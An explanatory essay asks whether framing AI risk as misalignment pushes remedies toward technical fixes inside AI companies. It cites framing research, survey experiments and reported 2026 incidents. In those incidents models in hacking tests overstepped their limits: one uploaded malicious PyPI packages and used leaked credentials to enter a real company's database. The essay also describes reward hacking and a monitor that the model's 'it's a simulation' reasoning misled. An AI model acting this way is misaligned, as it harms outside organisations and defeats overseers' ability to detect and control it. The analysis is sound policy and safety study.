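# Does framing AI risk as misalignment steer remedies toward technical fixes inside AI companies?

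## What is the misalignment framing, and what remedies could follow from it?

In AI safety research, misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Alignment research is the technical work of preventing this. The misalignment framing explains harm from AI mainly as the result of the goals or dispositions of a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. It puts less emphasis on the people who built the model, the firm that sold it and the officials who might have restrained them.

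Some critics argue that framing AI risk as misalignment draws attention away from limits on training, rules for release, liability for damage and the structure of the market. If the fault lies in the model, they say, repairing the model looks like the natural remedy, and the people best placed to repair it are employees of the company that trained it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related complaint in the title of their essay *AI safety is not a model property*. The critics' argument about remedies rests on factual claims about people, budgets and laws, so evidence can count for or against it, provided that misalignment is kept distinct from other sources of harm and "technical" is not used to mean "run by the company".

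### Misalignment, misuse and structural risk

In an everyday case of misalignment, someone might ask an AI assistant to check three hundred invoices for errors. The assistant checks forty and reports that all three hundred are clean, though nobody attacked the system or asked it to lie. Developers measure this kind of behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model that Anthropic announced in September. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has finished a task.

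A more serious case involves an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. In a cybersecurity exercise, it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI (the public repository from which most Python software is installed) and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

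Anthropic at first treated the episode as closer to an operational failure, because the model seemed to have believed that everything it touched was part of a simulation. It gave this account on July 30 in its first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the behavior reflected two forms of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

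Both accounts described the same events, but the explanation shifted from the test setup to the model, and with it the obvious remedy. The fix for a misconfigured network is better isolation, and the fix for a reckless model is different training. Anthropic pursued both. It granted that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents altogether, but it also held that a model should behave well when other defenses fail. The critique has to allow for cases like this one, in which experiments led to the change of description, because calling a harm misalignment can be a finding as well as a choice of emphasis.

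The usual classification of misalignment and related AI risks comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It defines misuse as the unethical use of AI by a person, most clearly a malicious one, such as a forger who makes a fake video or a criminal who automates phishing. Accidents are harms that arise when an AI system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misalignment falls under accidents in this classification, but so do harms caused by a plain breakdown or an engineer's slip.

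They added a further category, structural risk, in which harm comes from the incentives and competitive pressures around a technology. The technology itself may have changed those incentives and pressures. Such harm can occur even when nobody misuses anything and every system works as designed. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to locate the missiles and submarines held for that purpose, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve an AI system.

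Zwetsloot and Dafoe also used a 2018 accident to show how much the choice of category matters. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and early commentary blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that technical investment would not be enough while the pressure remained, and changing that pressure is work for legislatures, agencies and courts.

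The critique of the misalignment framing rests on a general point made by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They argued that talk of misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step in the chain of causes, meaning the person who abused the system or the system that failed, and steers policy toward that step too. Their argument is conceptual, with illustrations, and they did not measure whether officials or voters actually respond this way. It also supports the critique less directly than it first appears to, because it applies to misuse as much as to misalignment. The last-step measures they listed included restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the people responsible, neither of which a company can carry out on itself, so a narrow view of causes need not lead to a remedy inside the company.

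The structural category has been adopted unevenly since. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to review, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction. Its systemic risks are the effects of widespread AI use, such as those on jobs, and differ from structural risks. The survey treats the pressure to put speed ahead of safety as an obstacle to managing risks, not as a risk in its own right.

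### Who decides, from training to release

Which remedies are available depends on how a model is built and who makes the decisions at each stage. Bengio and colleagues divide the process into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, for example by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Next, the developer builds the model into a product, adding filters and tools, then releases it, and afterwards monitors and updates it. Testing continues throughout the later stages.

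The company makes nearly all of these decisions. It chooses the data and the size of the training run, though governments can influence these choices through rules on chips or data. It also chooses the target of post-training. Anthropic, for example, trains its models toward its own document, which it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also used outside testers, whose results inform the launch decision but don't determine it. Tests can miss problems no matter who runs them, and Anthropic's own pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed.

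AI companies also decide how to release their models. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so capable that the company gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's newest release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is a single model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organizations must apply to Anthropic to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

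The developer also does the monitoring after release, and it holds the records. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts for more incidents like the PyPI one. METR, an AI safety research group, is conducting an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff, but its agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders see the least of the models that companies use only internally.

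Governments enter this sequence at a few points, and in the United States mostly when developers choose to involve them. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also stated that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

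Ten days later the government used a different power, an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, which makes this a worry about misuse. The company objected to the order but repeated that government should have a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later and access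 returned.

### Four kinds of remedy

These episodes suggest sorting remedies by whether they are technical or legal and, separately, by who controls them. A technical remedy changes the system or what people know about it, while a legal remedy sets a rule about what people may do. "Legal" here is a loose term that includes a company's rules for itself. A practical way to tell who controls a remedy is to ask what happens if the company refuses.

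| | The company controls it | Someone else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | In-house technical fix: further training to make Claude less reckless | Public technical work: classified government tests of models' cyber abilities |
| **Legal** | Company self-governance: the decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview | External constraint: the export-control directive of June 2026 |

An in-house technical fix is a change to a model or its safeguards that the company designs, carries out and judges. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warned against reading too much into this improvement, since the newer models acted harmfully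 only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic did not need any outside body to agree that 30% was low enough.

Company self-governance consists of rules that a developer sets for itself. Its main tool is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and describe such efforts as still largely voluntary. Misalignment features prominently in the documents that accompany these policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it first among the threats from AI systems acting autonomously, and describes the company's process for reviewing a model before staff start to use it.

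In public technical work, a government or another body outside the companies does the science. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models have cyber abilities strong enough to need special handling. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, has tested companies' models for years, and CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 the agency announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By the refusal test, the government's control is limited, because it decides what to measure but a company in a voluntary arrangement can decline to provide a model.

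An external constraint is a limit on a developer that someone else sets and can enforce. One example is the June directive, which Anthropic disagreed with but complied with the same day. Statutes are also external constraints, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for those that already apply to it, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

Much of the argument over the misalignment framing confuses one cell of the table with another. Someone who thinks that models may develop bad dispositions has a reason to want technical work, but a public laboratory could do that work, and a regulator could make release depend on the results. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting of its use. This argument concerns where to intervene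 and leaves open who should be in charge. People who diagnose misalignment can also support remedies outside the top left cell. For example, in the assessment where it blamed its model's recklessness, Anthropic also called for coordinated and verifiable pacing of frontier development so that alignment research has time to keep up. Such pacing would be an external constraint if someone outside the companies could enforce it.

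### Three claims that evidence can test

According to the critique, the misalignment framing pushes remedies toward the top left cell and away from the bottom right. The critique contains three claims, and each could be true even if the others are false.

The first claim is that **the framing changes which remedies people favor.** To test this, researchers could describe the same harm to two groups, blaming the model's goals in one version and the company's decisions in the other, and then ask both groups what should be done. The claim fails if the answers match, or if readers of the misalignment version want more outside control. The second result is quite possible, because people may see a machine with its own aims as a better reason to stop a company than to fund its researchers.

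Another claim is that **money and staff go to company research because of the misalignment framing.** Grants, budgets and headcounts can show where the resources are, but it is harder to show that the framing is the cause. Companies own the most capable models and the computers that run them, so alignment researchers might gather there however anyone described the problem. Support for the claim would have to come from funders and researchers who gave the framing as their reason, or from spending that changed when the framing did.

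The last claim, that **external constraints are weaker than they would otherwise be**, matters most for policy and is the hardest to check, because it compares existing laws with laws that might have existed. The closest substitute for that comparison is the political record, which shows what people worried about misalignment asked governments to do, who opposed them, and on what grounds. If they asked for binding limits and lost to opponents who cited cost or competition, the framing is a poor explanation for the weakness of the law. The June executive order is a small example of such grounds. Its stated reason for sparing developers is that heavy regulation would stifle American innovation, and it does not mention alignment research.

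## How does the argument that the framing favors company research go?

Critics rarely lay out the whole argument that the misalignment framing favors company research. Each supplies a part of it, and the parts fit together in four steps:

1. The way people define a problem implies its solution.
2. The misalignment framing defines the problem as a defect in a model, and repairing a model takes people with access to it.
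3. Those people work for developers.
4. Developers therefore set the agenda, deciding what researchers study and when a problem counts as fixed.

The argument applies whether the worry about misaligned models is sincere or calculated, so it doesn't depend on bad faith.

### Framing and causal stories

The first premise draws on research on political communication. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgment or remedy. One of his examples was American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels' aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Readers who accepted this account of the problem and its causes had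 little left to decide about the remedy.

Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news presented the remedies as either war soon or sanctions first, with war likely later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. That idea got no publicity, so it won few supporters, and political leaders felt no pressure to consider it. The critics have the same kind of worry about AI, that researchers can argue energetically over which training method makes a model safest without anyone asking whether the company should have trained the model at all.

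The political scientist Deborah Stone developed a related idea, the causal story, in 1989. Most harms have many causes, and people in politics choose which ones to stress. Each choice puts the blame and the burden of reform on someone different. Stone sorted causal stories into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarizes. In an accidental story, such as one about a flood, nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused the harm, as when a company puts profits ahead of controlling its pollution. In a mechanical story, a machine, or people acting like one, carries out someone else's will. In an inadvertent story, someone acts deliberately but doesn't foresee the consequences.

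Misalignment fits this scheme awkwardly because the apparent wrongdoer is a machine, which no court can fine, so a speaker who uses the framing still has to say who is responsible for the machine. One speaker may treat a misaligned model as an accident of training that better science will prevent, while another may treat it as the foreseeable result of a company's haste. Both use the misalignment framing, but only the first speaker's version makes research the main remedy.

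"Implies" is too strong for the first premise. Entman warned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because they interpret what they read through beliefs they already hold. He also noted that a frame need not include a remedy. The premise is more plausible as a claim about tendencies, which experiments can measure.

### The critics' different complaints

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating the model as the main place to prevent harm. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they give the example of a phishing email that mentions an urgent project deadline and includes a link to click. The text is harmless, but the linked web page is malicious, and the model has no access to it. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Better defenses, such as email scanners, lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think people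 keep believing that safety is a property of the model because the belief is convenient. If it were true, companies could establish that a model was safe to release, and researchers could apply the technical methods they already have.

That explanation supports the fourth premise, but other parts of the essay count against the second. Narayanan and Kapoor list corporate "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, among the results of model-centered thinking. But they also list such external constraints as campaigns to restrict openly released models and governments' search for a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. They even grant that liability would be simpler if safety were a property of models, since companies would owe damages when their safety guarantees failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think such rules would be aimed at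 the wrong target, but they don't claim the rules would never arise. Their essay is also mainly about misuse, and they apply its argument to accidents less confidently.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the vocabulary of AI safety research with real accidents. They started from a well-known 2016 list by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues, which sorted safety problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. In the Uber crash of 2018, the test driver was looking at a phone, so the case resembled a textbook problem called "absent supervision". But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, found that Uber's managers could already review their drivers' behavior and rarely did. It blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016,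 the driver had the ability to override the system, a safety feature that research on "interruptible" systems recommends, but he had come to rely on the car's Autopilot too heavily to use it in time.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that AI safety research focuses too much on what a developer controls, such as a system's training and the reward it pursues. Their cases show that technical categories can hide a management failure. But they chose those cases to match items on the list, so the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. The Uber case also offers an answer to the critique, since an outside agency with the power to investigate was able to look beyond the technical description.

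Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, were more concerned with who sets priorities. They published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in 2023, just after the British government put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. They observed that large companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a "sociotechnical" one. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying AI within the larger social systems it belongs to. Stanford's account of a workshop he helped organize quotes him as hoping to combine technical work with an equally serious study of incentives and power.

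A recent version of the argument comes from the engineering of dangerous systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety arises from the way components, people and organizations interact, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The two aircraft differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. On this view, alignment training improves one component of a larger system. The paper says that many such methods confuse safety with better functioning and end up shifting responsibility to front-line developers and to the people who use the product.

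This critique goes further than the others because it would apply even if alignment research succeeded. But it is not specific to misalignment, since Kroll and colleagues make the same complaint about bias measures, content filters and model audits. They object to component-level thinking in general, and a government laboratory could think that way as easily as a company could.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay about the commercial setting of this research, supports the fourth premise more directly. It does not object to selling products, but argues that the need to sell them complicates building aligned systems and casts doubt on whether the resulting methods are suited to preventing a catastrophe. If that is right, companies influence the research agenda through ordinary product decisions, without needing to suppress anything. Anthropic's 2026 investigation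 of its own models revealed one such decision.

### The 2026 test incidents under two descriptions

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The PyPI episode worried Anthropic most. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real organization with a matching name, and took login credentials and several hundred rows of data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

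One can describe these events as a failure of the test arrangements, since neither Anthropic nor its partner, a firm called Irregular, had noticed that the machines were online. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took this view the day after the first disclosure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he recalled that he had called a similar breach by OpenAI's models a containment problem, and he drew the same lessons again. Irregular began its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

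The remedies that follow from this description are familiar from computer security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) lists several. Evaluators should cut off internet access by default and verify this before every test. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Prompts should give the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than claim "You do not have internet access", which may be false. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

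Describing the models' conduct leads to changes in training. Anthropic suspected that the trouble was partly caused by "reward hacking", in which a model learns to collect rewards without doing the assigned task. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that invited cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the company's public models did not behave as badly. The remedy was to repair or remove such exercises and to add others in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for giving up. This work requires access to the training process, which is consistent with the second premise.

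Anthropic was using both descriptions by August and kept both in its September assessment. There it called the configuration error the proximate cause and said the error had exposed a second failure, in the models' behavior. The assessment's experiments suggest that the right mixture differs from case to case. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the damage. Mythos 5 was much harder to deter, so better instructions alone look like a weaker remedy in its case.

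The assessment also traced part of the misconduct to a management decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was given some early exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries. The second was trained without them and was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within normal variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Researchers there later gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 more of the exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake made on imperfect information and says it won't accept such a compromise in more powerful models.

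This finding supports the critics, because a company weighed safety against usability, nobody outside had a say, and the remedy was a promise by the same company. But it also supports the misalignment framing, because investigators found the decision by asking why the model had behaved badly. If Anthropic had looked no further than the misconfigured network, it would have had no reason to reconsider how it trained Mythos 5.

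The order of Anthropic's remedies also fits the critique poorly, because they were more confined to AI companies when it described the incidents as operational. In July, when Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, nearly everything it proposed was for itself, its vendors or other AI companies to carry out, and it asked for no new government powers. It called for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development only in later posts, which also blamed misalignment, and it said in August that these limits would require government and industry to work together. The change in framing may not have caused this, since a public letter about pacing had appeared in the meantime and some of Anthropic's leaders had signed it.

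Critics can reply that some remedies appeared under neither description. Neither the July post nor the August one discusses liability to the organizations whose systems the models entered. Entman had this kind of omission in mind, but a company has an obvious reason to leave its own liability out of a public post, whatever it thinks went wrong.

### Who answers for a defective product?

The second premise is the weakest of the four. Repairing a model takes people with access to it, but someone outside the company could decide whether a repair is necessary and whether it has worked. A defect can also be a reason for outsiders to give the company orders.

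Car safety is the obvious comparison. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry once promoted the view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers, which left the problem to drivers, police and road builders. Ralph Nader attacked this view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which drew attention to the design of the cars. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the next year, and the federal government began to set safety standards for new cars. Engineers at the car companies still redesigned the cars, but they had to meet the government's standards. Blaming the product, which the industry had resisted, thus helped to bring in outside control.

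The example shows that a product-centered diagnosis can lead to regulation, but not that it usually does. Nader's book was one of several influences on the law. Kroll and colleagues read him as saying that car safety had no single cause and therefore no single solution, and they cite him to support their case against technical fixes.

Nobody thought a badly designed car had intentions, but a misaligned model can sound more like the driver than the car. The car industry used to blame reckless drivers, and "recklessness" is one of the two faults Anthropic found in its models. If the public takes that word to describe a defective product, the car comparison suggests that people will look to the manufacturer and then to the law. If they take it to describe a bad actor, the company may look more like a victim of its own creation, or like the only party able to discipline it.

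Some people who worry about advanced AI reject the comparison for another reason. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. The 2026 incidents illustrate one of the difficulties. All four happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior. A rule that applied only to finished products would therefore have missed them. This is an argument for stricter outside rules that also cover development.

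### The reply that rules need technical methods

Alignment researchers also reply to the critics that outside rules often depend on technical methods to enforce them. To enforce a ban on releasing dangerously misaligned models, for example, a regulator would need a test that detects them. Anthropic says that building tests that reliably predict a model's behavior in real use is still an open research problem, and that it may get harder as models learn to recognize when they are being tested.

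The PyPI incident shows how an apparently sensible rule could fail. Suppose a law had required companies to run an automated monitor over everything their models do, including their written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its own monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. An inspector who did not know this could have certified a monitor that would miss the worst of the four incidents.

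This reply shows that some external constraints need alignment research, but not that companies have to do it. It also has less force against rules that don't depend on judging a model's dispositions. A court can ask whether a model broke into someone's database without knowing why it did so, and an inspector can check whether a test network is sealed. Not all alignment researchers treat their subject as a company matter, either. Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both alignment researchers, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) with, among others, a staff member of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

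Outsiders mostly lack a right to the access that the work requires. METR, the research group investigating the incidents, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report on restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they say that their conclusions did not change. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, October 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems as its own employees. People can therefore study a company's models closely without working for it, which makes the third premise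 false as a general rule. But METR has this access because Anthropic chose to grant it, and a developer could refuse the same researchers unless a law required it to let them in.

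## Do experiments show that framing changes the remedies people support?

Since the 1980s, political scientists have tested in experiments whether the way news presents a problem changes whom people blame for it. The best-known experiments are in Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), a book about American television. Iyengar distinguished "episodic" news, which follows one person or event, from "thematic" news, which covers general conditions. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares the two to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens. A report about one AI model breaking into a database is episodic, while a report about competition between AI companies is thematic. Iyengar's results therefore bear on the critics' first claim, that the misalignment framing changes which remedies people favor.

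### Iyengar's television experiments

Iyengar recruited residents of Suffolk County, New York, who filled in questionnaires and watched videotaped news reports. Each group saw different coverage of the same issue, then explained what caused the problem and what should be done about it. *Framing responsibility for political issues* (1990) compared reports on poverty as a general condition with reports about one poor person. Viewers of the general reports tended to hold society responsible, while viewers of the individual stories more often blamed the poor. Iyengar (1996) described a similar pattern for terrorism and argued that episodic news, which covers individual cases or events, leads viewers to emphasize the actions of private people more than those of governments.

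The effect did not appear for unemployment. Viewers mostly blamed the economy and government policy whichever version they watched, probably because they already had a settled explanation. A later study, *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (2022), linked news coverage of the economic crisis to repeated surveys of the same people. Episodic news was associated with less blame of individuals, the reverse of Iyengar's pattern, and the effects depended on people's ideology. A story about a single misbehaving model therefore won't necessarily lead people to overlook the company or the law.

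Iyengar's 1989 article *How Citizens Think about National Issues* draws a more useful distinction, between responsibility for causing a problem and responsibility for treating it. On poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, Iyengar found that both judgments predicted people's opinions even after he accounted for party and ideology. People generally disliked whoever they thought had caused the problem and liked whoever they thought could relieve it. An AI company can have both roles, since it built the model and offers to repair it. A misalignment story could therefore hurt or improve the company's standing, depending on which role the reader notices.

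### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics make a related claim, that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

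Three groups of participants each read five headlines with opening lines, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they instead rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

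The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The main hint that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11, which wasn't statistically significant.

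This is good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to ordinary readers, but much weaker evidence about remedies. Someone can worry equally about biased hiring software and runaway AI, and still think that company engineers should fix both. The second experiment included questions about support for AI governance, but the main article doesn't report the answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also points out that the finding doesn't settle how such narratives affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

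Concern and policy preference can also change independently. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Using it improved people's opinion of the technology and didn't make them feel more at risk, yet it increased their support for progressive social policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, traced support for legal requirements largely to people's views on whether existing EU policy was adequate. On that account, a person could be very worried about misalignment and still want no new law if they thought someone was already handling the problem.

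### Whom people blame when a model misbehaves

Experiments published in 2026 come closer to testing the critique because they measure whom people blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans articles about AI written in either human-like or plainer language. In one passage, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. Across 815 participants, including a separate group described below, the human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings.

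The separate group of 97 people became less confident that testing can make AI safe after reading articles warning of catastrophe. The data were about 37 times more probable if confidence had changed than if it had not. They did not blame developers noticeably more or less. Safety testing is a large part of what companies offer as a technical remedy, so this result conflicts with the idea that alarming accounts of AI build faith in technical fixes. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask which policies people wanted, and the articles covered AI dangers in general, so the effect can't be attributed to misalignment in particular.

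*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) compared how people assign blame in different versions of a story. In the misuse version, a user told an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In a misalignment version, the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack. Participants blamed the AI more and the user less when the AI chose the harmful method. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's average blame score rose from about 47 in the misuse version to 74 in the misalignment version, while the user's fell from 87 to 50.

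If the critique is right, the company should benefit from this shift, but Carro and Lagnado found little sign of this in a further experiment. They added a developer to the story who had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. They blamed the user less than the earlier groups had, while their judgments of the AI hardly changed. People can thus hold a model and its maker responsible at once, at least when they are told what the maker did wrong, which news about a misaligned model may leave out.

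A study of mock jurors gives the critics better support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide legal fault for accidents among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of participants who passed the attention checks put some fault on the AI in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

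If the company were held responsible for its AI, it would take on the AI's whole share of the fault. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the user instead. This happened partly because some participants scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. A stricter measure that accounts for this scaling still found extra fault assigned to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments. Many American courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, so this shift could leave victims with less money. However, all participants read the same account of each case, so the experiment didn't test whether describing a harm as misalignment makes people blame the AI.

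### What people say they want done

A short message about AI can change policy preferences. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans favorable or unfavorable accounts of AI's environmental effects. The favorable account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to adopt AI. But the two accounts differed on whether AI does harm, while the critique concerns two explanations of the same harm.

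The best evidence on government rules versus company self-regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed pairs of invented policies to 14,239 people in seven countries. The policies varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg used people's choices to work out how much each feature mattered.

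Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control, but people in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation. People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable cared more about safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg don't report that they also cared more about having governments in charge. The critics' argument could therefore still hold, because a frightened public may demand safety without much minding who provides it. However, the policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and respondents might answer differently about training the most powerful models.

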